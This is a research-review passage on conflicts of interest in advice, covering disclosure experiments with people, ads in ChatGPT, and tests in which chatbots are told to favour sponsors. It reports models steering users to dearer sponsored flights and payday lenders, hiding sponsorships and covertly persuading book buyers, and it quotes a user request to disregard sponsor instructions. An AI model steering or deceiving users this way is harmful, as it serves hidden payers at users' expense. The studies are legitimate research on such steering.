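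Watson and Morgan (2024), in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, had pairs of people play an online game whose payoffs rewarded cooperation, competition or neither. The two players answered the same questions, one after the other. After a first attempt, the second player either received advice from the first player or saw the answer the first player had actually given, which Watson and Morgan call "spying".

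When the players were competing, advice was least honest and second players were least influenced by what they saw. Given the choice, most second players preferred to spy, which is sensible because the first player's private answer was not shaped for a rival. The researchers were surprised that when second players could choose what to see, advice influenced them more than spying did, even in the competitive game. The most likely reason is that the minority who asked for advice were more trusting to begin with. The experiment shows that people rely less on advice when incentives make it less honest, but it does not show that they reduce their reliance by the right amount.

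### When the listener has to find the lie

People do far worse when they have to judge from a speaker's manner. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) reviewed experiments with more than 24,000 judges and found that people told lies from truths with 54% accuracy. They correctly called 61% of true statements true but recognised only 47% of lies. Mascaro and Morin write that people do poorly even when they know the speaker well. American adults also report telling fewer than two lies a day, so listeners have few chances to learn what a lie looks like.

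A short calculation shows how little such judgments are worth. Suppose that one speaker in five is lying, and that a listener with average skill decides that a particular speaker is a liar. The listener reaches this verdict for 47% of liars and 39% of honest speakers, so the chance that the speaker really is lying is

(0.2 × 0.47) / (0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.39) = 0.23.

The chance of a lie rises from 20% to 23% if the listener is suspicious, and falls only to 18% if the listener decides that the speaker is honest.

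Knowing who pays the speaker is much more useful. Oktar and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Gierth and Bromme in which a scientist presented misleading evidence. People interpreted the evidence more accurately if they learned that the scientist was connected to a lobby group. This is the main argument for making advisors disclose their interests, since disclosure would replace a task people do badly with one they seem to do well.

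### Advisors who disclose a conflict of interest

Governments and professions have relied heavily on this argument. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest involves disclosure. For example, eleven of the sixteen analysts who followed the American energy company Enron rated its stock a "buy" less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy in 2001. After Enron collapsed, the main response to conflicts of interest among stock analysts was to make them disclose their interests.

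In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effects of disclosing conflicts of interest. They divided 147 students into estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in each of six jars, and advisors, who helped them. The jars held between about $10 and $27. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisors could examine it closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Daylian Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

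Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess, and some advisors earned money on the same terms. Others earned more the further the estimator's guess rose above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. Half of these conflicted advisors' reports carried a note in large bold type, directly under the suggestion, saying that the advisor's pay depended on how high the estimator guessed. Advisors also privately recorded their honest estimates and could earn a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how much advisors exaggerated.

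| Average per jar | Advisor paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
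| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure changed the advisors' behaviour more than the estimators'. Conflicted advisors suggested values about $3 above their private estimates when the conflict was hidden and about $7 above when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the bias. The disclosed advice was nearly $8 higher than advice from an advisor paid for accuracy, and estimators discounted it by only about $4 more.

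Cain offers two reasons why advisors exaggerate more after disclosure. They may expect the listener to discount their advice, and raise their suggestion to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing.

The coin jars are an awkward test of how estimators handle biased advice, because students generally underestimated the money in them and inflated advice sometimes brought their guesses closer to the truth. The average guess after disclosure was $18.14, almost exactly the true average of $18.16, but estimators still did worse because their guesses were more scattered. Both the increase in discounting after disclosure and the fall in estimators' earnings were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

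A second experiment, with 261 people, fixed most of these problems. Participants estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university in Pittsburgh, which had sold for $175,000 to about $200,000. Estimators received a photograph, a map and a full description of each house, and advisors also saw its tax valuation and the prices of similar houses. Each estimator kept the same advisor for all four houses, and the advisors had to write out the disclosure by hand.

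This time disclosure clearly made estimators discount the advice more. The average difference between the suggestion and the guess rose from about $11,000 to about $26,000. But advisors also exaggerated more, raising their suggestions from about $31,000 above their private estimates to about $52,000 above. Estimators who knew about the conflict still guessed more than $25,000 higher than those whose advisors were paid for accuracy. Estimators earned an average of $0.87 per house when they knew about the conflict, $1.37 when they did not, and $1.86 when their advisors had no conflict.

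Neither experiment gave people much chance to learn. The researchers announced the true values in the last three coin rounds and the last two house rounds, but this did not help the estimators. Two or three rounds is far fewer than the forty or so recommendations that a careful record-keeper would need in the earlier example of a sometimes-paid advisor. Real house buyers learn even less, because few find out what the houses they turned down sold for.

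In these studies, disclosure led listeners to discount the advice more, which helped them, but it also led advisors to exaggerate more, which hurt them. These two effects need not occur together when the advisor is a machine. Software has no guilt for disclosure to relieve, so Cain's second reason for the exaggeration doesn't apply to it. The first reason could still apply to the people who write an assistant's instructions, because a business that expects users to discount the assistant's advice could instruct it to push harder.

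### Why people discount too little

Estimators who knew about the conflict still had to guess how strongly it affected the advice. Cain argues that people tend to think of a conflicted advisor as someone who lies for money, but that advisors more often become biased without realising it. The coin experiment offers slight evidence of this. Advisors who earned more when estimators guessed high also made higher private estimates, even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. A listener who looks only for dishonesty will make too little allowance for bias in an advisor who is obviously sincere.

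People also make exceptions for their own advisors. Cain cites a 1998 study in which many patients accepted that gifts from drug companies could influence doctors, but few thought their own doctor would be affected. Disclosure can even increase trust. A patient who hears that a drug's manufacturer funds his doctor's research may conclude that the doctor is unusually open, or that she must know the drug well.

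Even a listener who knows which way advice is slanted may find it hard to set aside. Once people have a number in mind, their own estimates drift toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, with $100 prizes to encourage accuracy, and first showed them a possible answer that was 50% too high or too low. For the population of the United States, then 281 million, the suggestion was 422 million or 141 million. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read that it was random, or that its source might have been trying to influence them in either direction. The students' answers followed the suggested numbers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

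Jurors show the same tendency with a plaintiff's lawyer, who obviously wants a large award. In a mock trial that Cain describes, the lawyer asked some jurors for between $15 million and $50 million, and others for between $50 million and $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, respectively, even though the judge had told the jurors that lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

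These results concern numerical estimates, and a recommendation of one product over another may not influence people to the same degree. But they do show that knowing about an advisor's motive and its direction is not always enough to cancel its effect.

Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people who learned of an advisor's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Once both sides know what the advisor stands to gain, rejecting the advice can look like accusing the advisor of dishonesty or refusing them a favour. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the advisor, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. Someone alone with a chatbot already has privacy and time to reconsider, so they may feel less of this pressure,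 unless they feel that they owe the chatbot some politeness.

In these experiments, disclosure lowered participants' trust in the advice but made them more likely to follow it. A researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that disclosure was protecting them.

### When disclosure helps

Cain expects disclosure to help people who know how much a particular conflict tends to distort advice, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers, and to do little for patients or first-time house buyers. He does not claim that it usually backfires. A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it alongside unbiased advice.

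Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, again used jars of coins but gave advisors reputations to protect. They agree that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients. That would be reassuring in a market with many AI assistants, provided that users could tell which ones had advised them well.

Other laboratory studies have found more favourable effects of disclosure. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that many of these studies are unrealistic because they make it obvious that the advisor is lying on purpose, so participants know to ignore the advice. A patient whose doctor has accepted lunch from a company does not know whether to ignore the prescription, since the doctor probably believes in it and may well be right. Cain and Banker think that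 disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in medicine. Both authors have a stake in this debate, as Cain's experiments are among those that found harm, but their explanation fits the evidence on how people think about bias.

### Flattery that people see through

A motive can also be obvious without disclosure, as when a shop compliments its customers. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied people's reactions to a store's advertising that praised their taste in clothes. The store clearly wanted their business, and when participants had time to think, they discounted the praise and corrected their opinion of the store. But measures of their immediate, less considered reaction showed that the flattery had left a favourable impression, which persisted alongside the corrected opinion.

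The favourable impression also had more influence on later behaviour than the corrected opinion did. Participants allowed for the motive in what they said, yet the compliment still influenced them to some extent. Chan and Sengupta's result is a reason for caution about relying on what people say about a speaker who has something to gain, including their ratings in the credit card experiments.

It also helps explain why people look so rational in those experiments and so easily led in the others. Participants in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* rated the same recommendation with no bonus, a small one and a large one, so they had almost nothing to think about except the bonus's effect. This resembles the side-by-side comparison that helped people in the 2011 follow-up. A real customer usually gets one recommendation from one person, with no unpaid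 version to compare it with. Even a customer who hears about the bonus may therefore discount the advice too little, and one who never hears about it is unlikely to work out that it exists.

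## Deployed assistants, tests of models and surveys of users

ChatGPT has carried paid advertising since February 2026, and OpenAI promises that advertisers have no influence on its answers. But a shop or booking site that builds its own assistant on a language model may want the assistant to favour its sponsors, and researchers have tested what models do when given that instruction.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and in Google's AI answers

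On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced a plan to test ads in ChatGPT. Two days earlier, Google had denied any current plans for ads in its chatbot app, Gemini, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026). OpenAI's test began in the United States on 9 February. Under the terms in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), adults on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, would see ads, while people on more expensive plans would not. Free users could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day. According to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week and a little over 50 million subscribe, so most users are on a plan with ads. By August, OpenAI had also launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

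OpenAI places ads below ChatGPT's answers and labels them as sponsored. In OpenAI's example, a user gets tips for planning a potluck dinner, followed by a separate listing for an enchilada kit from a grocer. The system chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. When several advertisers qualify, they compete in an auction. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click and explains that the auction also considers relevance, so the highest bidder does not always win. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets the conversation and runs the auction.

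OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." On another help page, it adds that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its responses. An OpenAI representative quoted by Search Engine Land also said that the model has no information about whether an ad is present unless the user asks about it. If all of this is accurate, ads in ChatGPT are like those printed beside newspaper articles. Readers can see which part is paid for, and the ads give them little reason to doubt the rest.

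OpenAI has quickly changed its rules about which ads may appear and where. At first it kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance ads, and *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) counted four changes to the rules since March. In October OpenAI confirmed that it was testing ads that appear while the user waits for an answer (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). OpenAI did not withdraw its promise about answers in any of these changes, but they show that its early limits on advertising were not permanent.

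Google had started earlier. In May 2025 it began showing ads to desktop users in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, and by December it had extended them to eleven more countries. It also shows ads in AI Mode, a version of search that works more like a chatbot. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) describes a count of holiday-season ads in both Google products and in ChatGPT across five shopping categories.

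### How many ads people see, and who sees them

Estimates of how often ChatGPT shows ads vary widely, and most come from marketing firms. SE Ranking, a search-marketing firm, ran 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). One ad in seven did not fit the subject of the chat. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, from the marketing firm Evertune, gives a lower rate, based on more than 401,000 prompts in May and June. The two firms used different prompts at different times, so both figures could be right. Search Engine Land put the rate on the free plan at about one ad for every five questions, and noted that users who ask about a brand such as Netflix sometimes see an ad for a direct competitor.

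Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, discuss an audit of who sees the ads. They carried it out with Ro Encarnación and published it in August as *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*. The team created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the accounts received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers across more than 127,000 conversations, or roughly one ad for every 35 conversations.

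Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods received more ads. Each additional $1,000 in median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98. Over a difference of $50,000, that compounds to 0.98^50, or about 0.36, so the odds in the richer neighbourhood would be little more than a third of those in the poorer one. The audit cannot identify the cause, which might be advertisers' choices, the auction or what the simulated users talked about. It found no significant relationship with race, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

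The auditors also found that the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, which supports OpenAI's description of how it displays them. This finding is much weaker evidence for OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence the answers, because a slanted answer would have no label for auditors to count. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises this objection on behalf of ordinary users, who cannot examine how OpenAI trains the model. Outside researchers could at least compare answers from accounts with and without ads to see whether advertisers get more favorable treatment on the accounts with ads. But a difference might only mean that the two plans use different models.

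*Advertising Will Change AI*, a commentary from a Canadian internet-policy clinic, argues that advertisers are a second customer whose money will eventually pull the product away from its users' needs. This is a prediction about OpenAI's future conduct, but the divergent incentive it identifies is real. A company that charges advertisers by the click earns more when conversations turn to things people can buy, even if no advertiser ever alters an answer.

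### What models do when a business asks them to favour sponsors

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of steering that OpenAI says it does not allow in ChatGPT. They had 23 language models act as booking assistants for a travel website that earned extra commission from certain airlines. Prioritising those airlines was only a suggestion in the website's instructions, so a model could recommend another flight without disobeying. The customer had chosen a route and a date but did not know which flights were available.

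In the first experiment, the model chose between two flights on similar schedules. The sponsored one cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so a model's bias toward a particular airline could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer type and reasoning setting (whether the model worked through the problem in writing before answering).

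Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The table shows the results for five well-known models. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which the customer asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. They cover only the trials in which the model mentioned a sponsored flight anyway. The ranges show the lowest and highest rates across customer types and reasoning settings.

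| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Described the sponsored flight more favourably | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

In the second experiment, every model interrupted bookings to mention a sponsored flight, at rates ranging from about 30% to 100%. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops. Omissions were more of a problem. When the models raised a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, which Wu and colleagues think could break American rules on deceptive advertising. They also left out the price 21% of the time, though it was mostly older or weaker models that did this.

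Checking the assistant's statements for falsehoods would therefore not have helped the customer. The best clue would have been the price. A customer who saw the assistant repeatedly suggest a flight at twice the price might well ask why, but would have less reason to be suspicious if the sponsored product cost the same and was slightly worse.

A model could also do well on one measure and badly on another. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight less often than the other four models in the table and almost never praised it unduly, but it hardly ever told the customer about the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast promoted the sponsored flight most strongly but disclosed the sponsorship most often.

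### Richer customers and bigger commissions

The models inferred how wealthy customers were from their occupation and other details in the request. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of apparently wealthy customers and 49% of poorer ones. The difference was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 57 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. The Gemini figure is uncertain because its recommendation rate for poorer customers is 27% in the paper's introduction but 0% in the results section.

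Reasoning widened the gap between wealthy and poorer customers, so it did not make the models more loyal to all customers. It raised the rate for wealthy customers by about 17 points and lowered it for poorer ones by 9, although the second change could be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues then tried to separate concern for the customer from concern for the company. Their model of the assistant resembles Oktar and colleagues' model of a human speaker. If the two flights are equally good apart from price, the chance that the assistant recommends the sponsored one is

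P = σ[α + β × (c_n − c_s)/w + γ × r × c_s]

Here c_s and c_n are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. The weights β and γ measure how much the recommendation depends on the customer's interest and the company's, respectively, and α is a general tendency to recommend the sponsor. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

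Dividing the price difference by wealth reflects the idea that a given sum matters less to a rich person. An extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but less than 0.4% of the wealth of someone with $200,000. Most of the models responded to the customer's wealth. They responded less consistently to the commission rate, perhaps partly because some already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly make them do so more.

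Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Each cell of the table shows how many times the model recommended the sponsored flight in 100 trials.

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

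Raising the commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference to this model's recommendations, whereas people in the credit card experiments distrusted a recommendation more when the bonus was larger. Learning that the commission was only 1% would therefore give a customer no good reason to trust an assistant like this one more. Commission size could still matter in practice, because a company that earns more from a sponsor may write stronger instructions.

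Some recommendations were clearly bad for the customer. When customers could afford only the cheaper flight, the 23 models recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average. When customers could not afford either flight, the rate rose to 32%.

Wu and colleagues also tried instructing the models to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Many models shifted in the intended direction, but only partly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when instructed to put the customer first, whereas Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended it much less often under all three instructions. A business that wants an honest assistant would need to test the assistant's behavior as well as write a good instruction.

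### Study services and payday loans

A third set of tests used requests unrelated to travel. In one, a student asked for help with a maths problem, and the instructions encouraged the model to promote study services if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Every model solved the problem, so none withheld help to create demand for the sponsor. GPT-5.1 never mentioned a sponsored service, but Claude 4.5 Opus did in 25% of its answers, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%.

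In the other, a person in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested them in at most 1% of trials. Each of the other nine models suggested them in more than 60% of trials, although the instructions again allowed promotion only when it was necessary for the user's benefit.

Maier and colleagues repeated this test with ten models that anyone can download and two from OpenAI. They counted a promotion in 958 of 1,000 trials with the downloadable models and in all 200 trials with the OpenAI models. These figures may be too high, because the researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it warned against payday loans. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated the overcount at below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a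 figure that low.

### Asking the assistant for a table

Maier and colleagues also repeated the flight test with their twelve models, ten of which Wu and colleagues had not used. When the user made no special request, the models recommended the sponsored flight in 17% to 81% of trials. All ten downloadable models recommended it more often to wealthy customers, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. A soft instruction can therefore steer models other than those in the original study.

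They then asked what a customer could do about it, and added one of four short requests to the customer's message.

| Request added to the message | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
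| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table worked best and needs no technical knowledge. On GPT-4o, one of the two OpenAI models, it cut sponsored recommendations from 45% to zero, while the best instruction from the website's side cut them only to 26%. But the request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone did nearly as well on the downloadable models. The experiment does not show how much the table adds, or whether customers who asked only for a table would then choose well themselves.

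The rule worked because price was the main difference between the flights. Someone choosing a mattress or a pension cannot tell the assistant to pick the cheapest. They could still ask for a table, but the assistant would decide which products and features to include, and a sponsor could influence that choice as easily as it influences a recommendation.

Neither study had human participants, so the results show that a request can undo the steering, but not that customers would think to make it. Only a customer who already suspects that the assistant has sponsors would make the second request in the table. People could make the others out of habit with any assistant, whether or not they are suspicious, and Maier and colleagues therefore recommend teaching these requests in schools.

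### How far to trust the numbers

Both teams used another language model to read the replies and classify, for example, whether the assistant had disclosed a sponsorship. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies from the first flight test to three judges, which classified 47%, 65% and 71% of them as recommending the sponsored flight. The judges differed more on disclosure. Two judges from OpenAI found an undisclosed sponsorship in about a third of the replies to the second test, while the other judge, one of the downloadable models, found one in 5%. The finding that models often leave out the sponsorship thus depends partly on what a judge counts as disclosure. The effect of asking for a table was almost the same under all three judges.

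Small technical choices also affected the results. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the judge ran out of space before reaching a verdict, and the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7%. In another attempt, the judge read the model's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the customer.

One of their arguments for a close match with the original study is weaker than it looks, because the α values it compares for GPT-3.5, 0.81 in the replication and 0.86 in the original, are probably on different scales. Wu and colleagues report an α of 0 for Claude 4.5 Opus with extended reasoning, which never recommended the sponsored flight to wealthy customers, so their α appears to be a probability. The replication's α is on the scale inside the brackets of the formula, where 0.81 corresponds to a probability of about 69%. The direct counts are better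 evidence, and they gave 61% for GPT-3.5.

### From the laboratory to real assistants

These experiments show what models do when a business tells them to favour sponsors. They don't show that ChatGPT or any other public assistant has such instructions. OpenAI describes a different system for its ads, in which the model that writes the answer takes no part in choosing or presenting them. Wu and colleagues accessed the GPT-5.1 model in the table directly and gave it their own instructions. AI companies have since released newer models.

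This steering is more likely in assistants that other businesses run. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a finding that more than 10,000 websites already use chatbots from outside suppliers, many of them for customer service, though that figure does not show how many of the chatbots favour a sponsor. The paper points out that the threat in these cases is the operator, who owns the system and has every right to instruct it, and that the harm reaches the customer as fluent advice. It also cites a survey that found designs that steer customers against their own interests on 11% of about 11,000 shopping websites, so some retailers evidently will use such methods when they can.

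OpenAI's rules allow instructions like the Acme store's, and the instruction in the flight test was milder. A shop can try such an instruction at almost no cost, because it only has to write a sentence or two and the model needs no new training.

### What users expect and accept

In April 2025, before ChatGPT carried ads, Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people about advertising in AI answers. Most (56%) expected ads within a year, while 12.5% did not. Only two people (4%) found such ads acceptable, while 65% found them unacceptable. Even a random sample of 48 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the survey is evidence that most of these respondents disliked the idea, but it does not provide a precise estimate for users in general.

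Participants also explained their concerns in their own words. More than a third of the answers mentioned trust and objectivity, and about a fifth raised the risk of false claims about the advertised product. One participant worried that people who trust AI often fail to notice hidden advertisements and make biased choices without knowing it. This worry is close to Maynard's hypothesis, and the participant who raised it already had the relevant persuasion knowledge. However, knowing that an assistant might hide an ad does not ensure that a user will spot one in a particular answer.

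OpenAI has reported more favorable results, announcing in March 2026 that ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result and did not explain what the metrics were. Steady trust could mean that users saw the ads, understood that they were separate from the answers and reasonably decided that the answers were as good as before. It could equally mean that users had paid no attention to the change. These explanations have opposite implications for vigilance, and a trust score cannot distinguish between them.

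Dislike of ads in principle may also not carry over to actual conversations. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), people used a chatbot that worked ads into its replies. The study found no significant difference in preference between answers with and without ads, and participants did not necessarily think worse of the chatbot, especially when it did not disclose the advertising. People who say in a survey that hidden ads are unacceptable can hardly object to one they have not noticed. Researchers have to steer people without warning and then ask what they saw to find out whether they notice.

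## Experiments in which a chatbot secretly steers its users

Researchers have given people chatbots with hidden instructions to favour certain options, then asked whether they noticed any steering. These chatbots changed many people's choices between products, and in the largest experiment most people did not notice the steering. A chatbot secretly instructed to shift users' political opinions over eight weeks barely changed them.

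### Two novels and a seller's chatbot

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of such steering. In January 2024, 528 people in the United Kingdom chose between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, which had similar prices and ratings on Amazon. Before choosing, they spent ten minutes asking a shopping assistant about the books. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had hidden instructions to subtly favour one randomly chosen book without lying.

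In one conversation, a participant said they mostly liked fantasy and crime. The assistant, which was meant to sell the realistic love story *Norwegian Wood*, admitted that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy. It then asked whether the participant enjoyed trying something new. When they said yes, it cited their adventurous spirit as a reason to pick *Norwegian Wood*. Checking the facts about either book would not have exposed this tactic.

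The share of people choosing a given book differed by 36 percentage points depending on which book the assistant favoured. No participants used a neutral assistant, so the effect of steering in one direction is uncertain. If a neutral assistant's result would have been halfway between the two, steering changed the choice of about 18 people in 100.

When asked afterwards, 61% of participants said that the assistant had tried to influence them, and 96% of those named the right book. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the 96% suggests that few of them were guessing. Participants had a good deal of help, though, since their instructions explained that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and they could earn £2 for answering correctly. Even so, 39% said they had noticed no influence.

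Noticing the influence gave people little protection, since the assistant still had a clear effect on those who said it had tried to influence them. The effect was somewhat larger among the others, but that difference could be due to chance. Those who noticed appear to have failed to discount the advice, because they knew that the assistant had a motive and which way it was pushing them, and followed the advice anyway. However, Werner and colleagues asked about influence only after people had chosen, so some may have recognised it only when asked. The purchase was also hypothetical, so participants who enjoyed the sales pitch had no reason to resist it.

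### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a much larger and more realistic test. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers, three quarters of whom used AI assistants at least a few times a week, to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. For each person, a computer randomly selected a fifth of the books they saw to treat as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to a book's quality or how well it suited the reader.

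About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop. The first was an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. In the second, a chatbot searched the catalogue and returned five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, but described them all neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books. Participants who used the third version got no warning about this. In the fourth, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored". In the fifth, they also told the chatbot to be subtle and hide what it was doing.

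| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Said they noticed bias | Accuracy of those who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
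| Persuasive chatbot hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The share who picked one was not significantly higher with the search page and only slightly higher, at 27%, with the neutral chatbot, so replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share to 61%, and even with the chatbot that hid its intent, the share was 41%.

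Each participant who used a chatbot talked to one of five models. Without the warning or the instruction to be subtle, the share choosing a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 people per model, differences of this size could be due to chance. Still, Claude Opus 4.5 had favoured the sponsor least of the well-known models in Wu and colleagues' flight test, where it was given only a mild suggestion and the sponsored flight cost hundreds of dollars more. In the book experiment, it was given a direct order, and the sponsored books were no more expensive on average than the others. A model's behaviour in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

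### Most people noticed nothing

The detection score combines the answers to two questions. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the proportion of these that were sponsored. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

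A low average could therefore mean that few people noticed anything, or that many did but named the wrong books. With the persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% of people said they had noticed bias, but on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two figures gives the score:

0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179

People therefore had difficulty noticing that the chatbot had a motive at all. Those who noticed usually worked out which books it favoured. In *Norwegian Wood* or *Kafka on the Shore*, too, nearly everyone who noticed the influence knew its direction.

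About 11% of people who used the search page or the neutral chatbot reported bias, but the books they named were sponsored only slightly more often than random guesses would be. This is the baseline for how many people report bias without having recognised the sponsored books. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% reported bias, which is not reliably more. They were right about which books were sponsored about two thirds of the time, so some of them had detected the hidden promotion.

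Much of the gap between Salvi and colleagues' 22% and Werner and colleagues' 61% may come from how the researchers set up the question. Werner's British participants knew that a seller was behind the assistant, compared only two books and could earn money by spotting the influence. Salvi's American participants with the unlabelled chatbot had neither the hint nor a bonus for a correct answer. Their situation is closer to that of someone opening a shopping assistant at home, so the 22% figure is the better guide to ordinary use.

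The word "bias" may also have lowered the figure. A participant who found the chatbot pushy might have thought of it as an eager bookseller and answered no. This problem is worst for the version with labels, where 60% of participants reported no bias even though the researchers had warned them about promoted books and marked each one. Some of them probably saw the labels but didn't consider an openly sponsored recommendation biased.

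### Faint praise for the competition

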